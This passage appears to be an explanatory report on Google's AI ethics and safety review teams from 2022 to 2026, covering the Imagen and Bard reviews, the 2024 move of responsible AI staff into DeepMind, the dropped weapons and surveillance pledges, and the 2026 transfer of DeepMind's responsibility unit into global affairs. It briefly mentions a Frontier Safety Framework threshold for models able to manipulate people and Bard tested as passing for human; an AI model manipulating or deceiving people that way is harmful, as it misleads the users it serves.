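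The merger separated Croak's researchers from many of the people making Google's largest models. Croak's organization and Brain had belonged to the same division, but now they had different bosses. This was a drawback for Croak's group, which relied on persuasion.

Google DeepMind also has its own ethical review, which it describes on its website's *Responsibility & Safety* page. A Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president of responsibility Helen King, checks the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. A second council, led by cofounder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks.

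Google DeepMind calls the first council "longstanding", so it probably existed before the merger. If so, Brain's model builders came under the council when they joined, and the review of Google's most advanced models shifted towards the laboratory that made them. This is an inference from the council's job, since Google DeepMind doesn't discuss the merger on the page. Gennai's team, outside the laboratory, continued to review products.

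Google described a similar division of labor in its February 2026 progress report. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while other experts and forums review the many applications that use them. The people who work most closely with a model probably understand its risks best, but they also work for the lab that wants to release it.

### The Responsible Innovation team

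In 2022, before splitting up Gennai's team, Google moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called the move a "milestone moment" and said it would centralize AI governance across its products.

The team's reviewers estimated a project's risk from how bad a possible harm would be, how likely it was and how often it might happen. They also considered the harm of not launching. For example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease might raise fairness or privacy concerns, but withholding it could leave patients worse off. The reviewers could approve the project, approve it with recommendations or ask for a broader redesign. Google approved most projects as long as the product team adopted the reviewers' suggestions. Some projects needed several rounds of review, and LaMDA had been through eleven by the end of 2022.

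Reviews could change a project, as happened with Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The reviewers saw that it could produce deepfakes, violent or pornographic images and harmful stereotypes of people, so Google blocked it from depicting people, even in internal tests. The employees testing it were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such limit.

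Researchers looked for a narrower restriction. They generated 20,000 artificial faces and tested whether existing software could identify those that could pass for photographs. The software worked well, so they allowed Imagen to depict people as long as no face looked photographic. But in small internal tests, the model also tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release Imagen.

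A year later, Google was more willing to release such tools. It wrote at the end of 2023 that it had weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation from realistic images of people against their usefulness to small businesses and artists. It chose to release the technology with strict testing and filters. Most of the more than 500 AI Principles reviews that year concerned adding generative models to products, services and features. Google also stopped Bard from claiming to be human and limited its use of personal pronouns, after finding in tests that people might sometimes mistake it for a person.

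Meanwhile, Google was making these reviews part of its general system for managing business risks. A single process before launch would compare early product designs with existing law, expected legislation, industry standards and the AI Principles. This was a practical way to handle hundreds of projects, but because it considered ethical and legal questions together, a manager short of time may treat legal compliance as enough to launch.

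In January 2024 Gennai left her post. Google moved 90% of her 30-person team to Trust and Safety, which was then part of global affairs, the division that handles lobbying, public policy and compliance. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, a short news summary, described her departure as sudden and said employees doubted that Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. They did not know how the reviews would continue.

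Google replied that the work would continue and that the change put it at the center of the company's trust and safety efforts. Most of the reviewers stayed together, which supports the claim that the work would continue. The loss of Gennai is harder to judge, because she had founded the team and led it since 2018, but people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that she overruled her own reviewers on Bard.

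### The move to Google DeepMind in April 2024

Early in 2024, Google paused image generation in Gemini after the model produced historically inaccurate pictures that sometimes replaced white people with Black, Native American or Asian people. Imagen's testers had worried about the opposite error two years earlier. Pichai called the Gemini results "biased" and "completely unacceptable", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*.

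That April, Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google Research's remaining model-building teams were moving there too. Other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, he said, where Google was investing more in testing AI. He expected the changes to make it clearer who was responsible at each stage and to help the people working on models and products learn from each other. He didn't mention the Gemini pictures, though they may have added to the pressure for a change.

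The move partly reversed the effect of the 2023 merger by putting responsible AI researchers back in the same organization as the model builders. The researchers might now see problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. But they also answered to the leaders of a laboratory that was competing to release better models, and those leaders could influence their budgets and careers. Critics of the 2021 pledge had raised a similar objection.

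Pichai ended the note by telling employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google had just fired 28 people after a sit-in over its ties to Israel, so he was probably not thinking of the ethics researchers. But many of them studied race, gender and the power of technology companies, subjects on which it can be hard to separate a research finding from a political dispute.

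### What Croak kept

Pichai did not name Croak or any of her groups, so it is unclear from his note how much of her organization moved. He listed three areas for Google Research to focus on: computing systems, foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society. The list did not include responsible AI, which he had named as part of the division's work a year earlier.

However, some staff may have stayed at Google Research. Jamila Smith-Loud's speaker page for Google I/O, the company's developer conference, lists her as research manager for responsible AI there. The conference took place in May 2024, a month after Pichai's announcement, so either her group had not moved or the page gave an outdated title.

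Croak was still at Google in 2026. *The Art of Possible*, the MVAAFF film festival's page for a screening of a documentary about her, lists her as vice president of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML (machine learning). "Foundational ML" closely matches one of the areas Pichai left with Google Research. "Human Centered AI" resembles the old name of her organization, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, without the words "Responsible AI".

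Croak most likely stayed in Google Research with the groups that studied how people use technology, took on more general machine learning research, and gave up some or all of the responsible AI groups. The evidence for this is mainly a job title. The festival's description of the film is promotional. It credits her with ensuring that Google's advanced research has "ethical foundations" but gives no details of her staff. These sources don't list the groups that moved or show what happened to the remaining members of the Ethical AI team.

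### Changes to the rules

In February 2025 Google removed from the AI Principles its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This mattered to ethics reviewers wherever they worked, because they applied the Principles in their reviews.

Gennai's team had spent part of 2022 turning the surveillance promise into a usable test. Reviewers first considered what a system would do and whom it would watch, then who would use it, and finally which safeguards could limit the harm, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. Reviewers could still ask these questions after 2025, but they no longer had a published ban to cite if a manager disagreed with the answer.

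The change also damaged trust inside Google DeepMind. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) traced a union drive among the laboratory's London staff to this change. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Staff in London began trying to unionize in May, and Alex Turner, a researcher on the laboratory's AI safety team, resigned over the deal in June.

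### The DeepMind responsibility unit in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of the laboratory to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over from him, with responsibility for Gemini and frontier AI research, and reported directly to Pichai. Dean left after 27 years at Google to start an independent company for scientific research. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) presented the changes as a way to speed up work on models while Hassabis concentrated on the future of AI and science.

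Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied that power was shifting and said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and freedom in research.

Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move about 90 AI responsibility staff out of the laboratory and into global affairs. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The team probably answered to King, the laboratory's vice president of responsibility.

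The unit's work included testing whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google uses such tests in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model's dangerous abilities could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Before releasing Gemini 3 in 2025, Google checked it against these thresholds, gave outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute early access, and published its reasons for considering the model safe to deploy.

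The unit also studied how people interact with chatbots and how the conversations affect them psychologically. Some of this work may overlap with a newer threshold in the framework, which covers models that can manipulate people well enough to cause serious harm. Researchers in any department can survey a chatbot's users, but weapons tests are most useful before a model's release, when testers need its developers' cooperation.

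*Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an article by the free-expression group Blueprint for Free Speech, relayed the *Journal*'s account that team members feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so might not know which research questions to ask. They also feared for the independence of their research and their ability to detect threats. Some were worried enough to ask to join research groups that were staying in the laboratory, but Google turned them down. It isn't clear how many asked.

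Google said in a statement that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The company denied that the reorganization would harm its safety work, but the statement did not mention the unit's independence or its access to Gemini's developers.

The explanation makes some sense. Most of Gennai's former team had gone to Trust and Safety, which in 2024 was also part of global affairs. If it was still there in 2026, Google was putting the people who tested models in the same division as those who reviewed products, where they could share methods and avoid repeating each other's tests.

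But the company had given almost the opposite reason in April 2024, when Pichai moved responsible AI teams into the laboratory so that they would be near the models. Two years later, the staff who feared losing access were in effect making the same argument. Google didn't explain in its statement why being near other responsibility teams now mattered more than being near the models.

The move could make the unit more or less independent. It would no longer answer to the executives responsible for releasing Gemini, which might make it easier to report that a model was unsafe. But it would join a division whose lobbyists try to influence AI regulation and whose policy staff defend the company in public, and a finding that Gemini harms vulnerable users would be awkward for them too. Much would depend on whether the unit could publish such a finding or delay a release, and Google's statement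 covered neither.

These reports do not connect the 90 people with Croak's 2021 team. Some researchers who moved from Google Research in 2024 could have joined the unit, but DeepMind also had its own responsibility staff, and Croak still held a senior post elsewhere in the company. The figures therefore do not show that a team of 100 or 170 had shrunk to 90.

*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that the transfer was planned for early September as part of a wider reorganization. All three accounts appeared before the move was due, so they show what Google had decided by the end of August, but not whether it completed the transfer or what happened to the unit's access afterwards.
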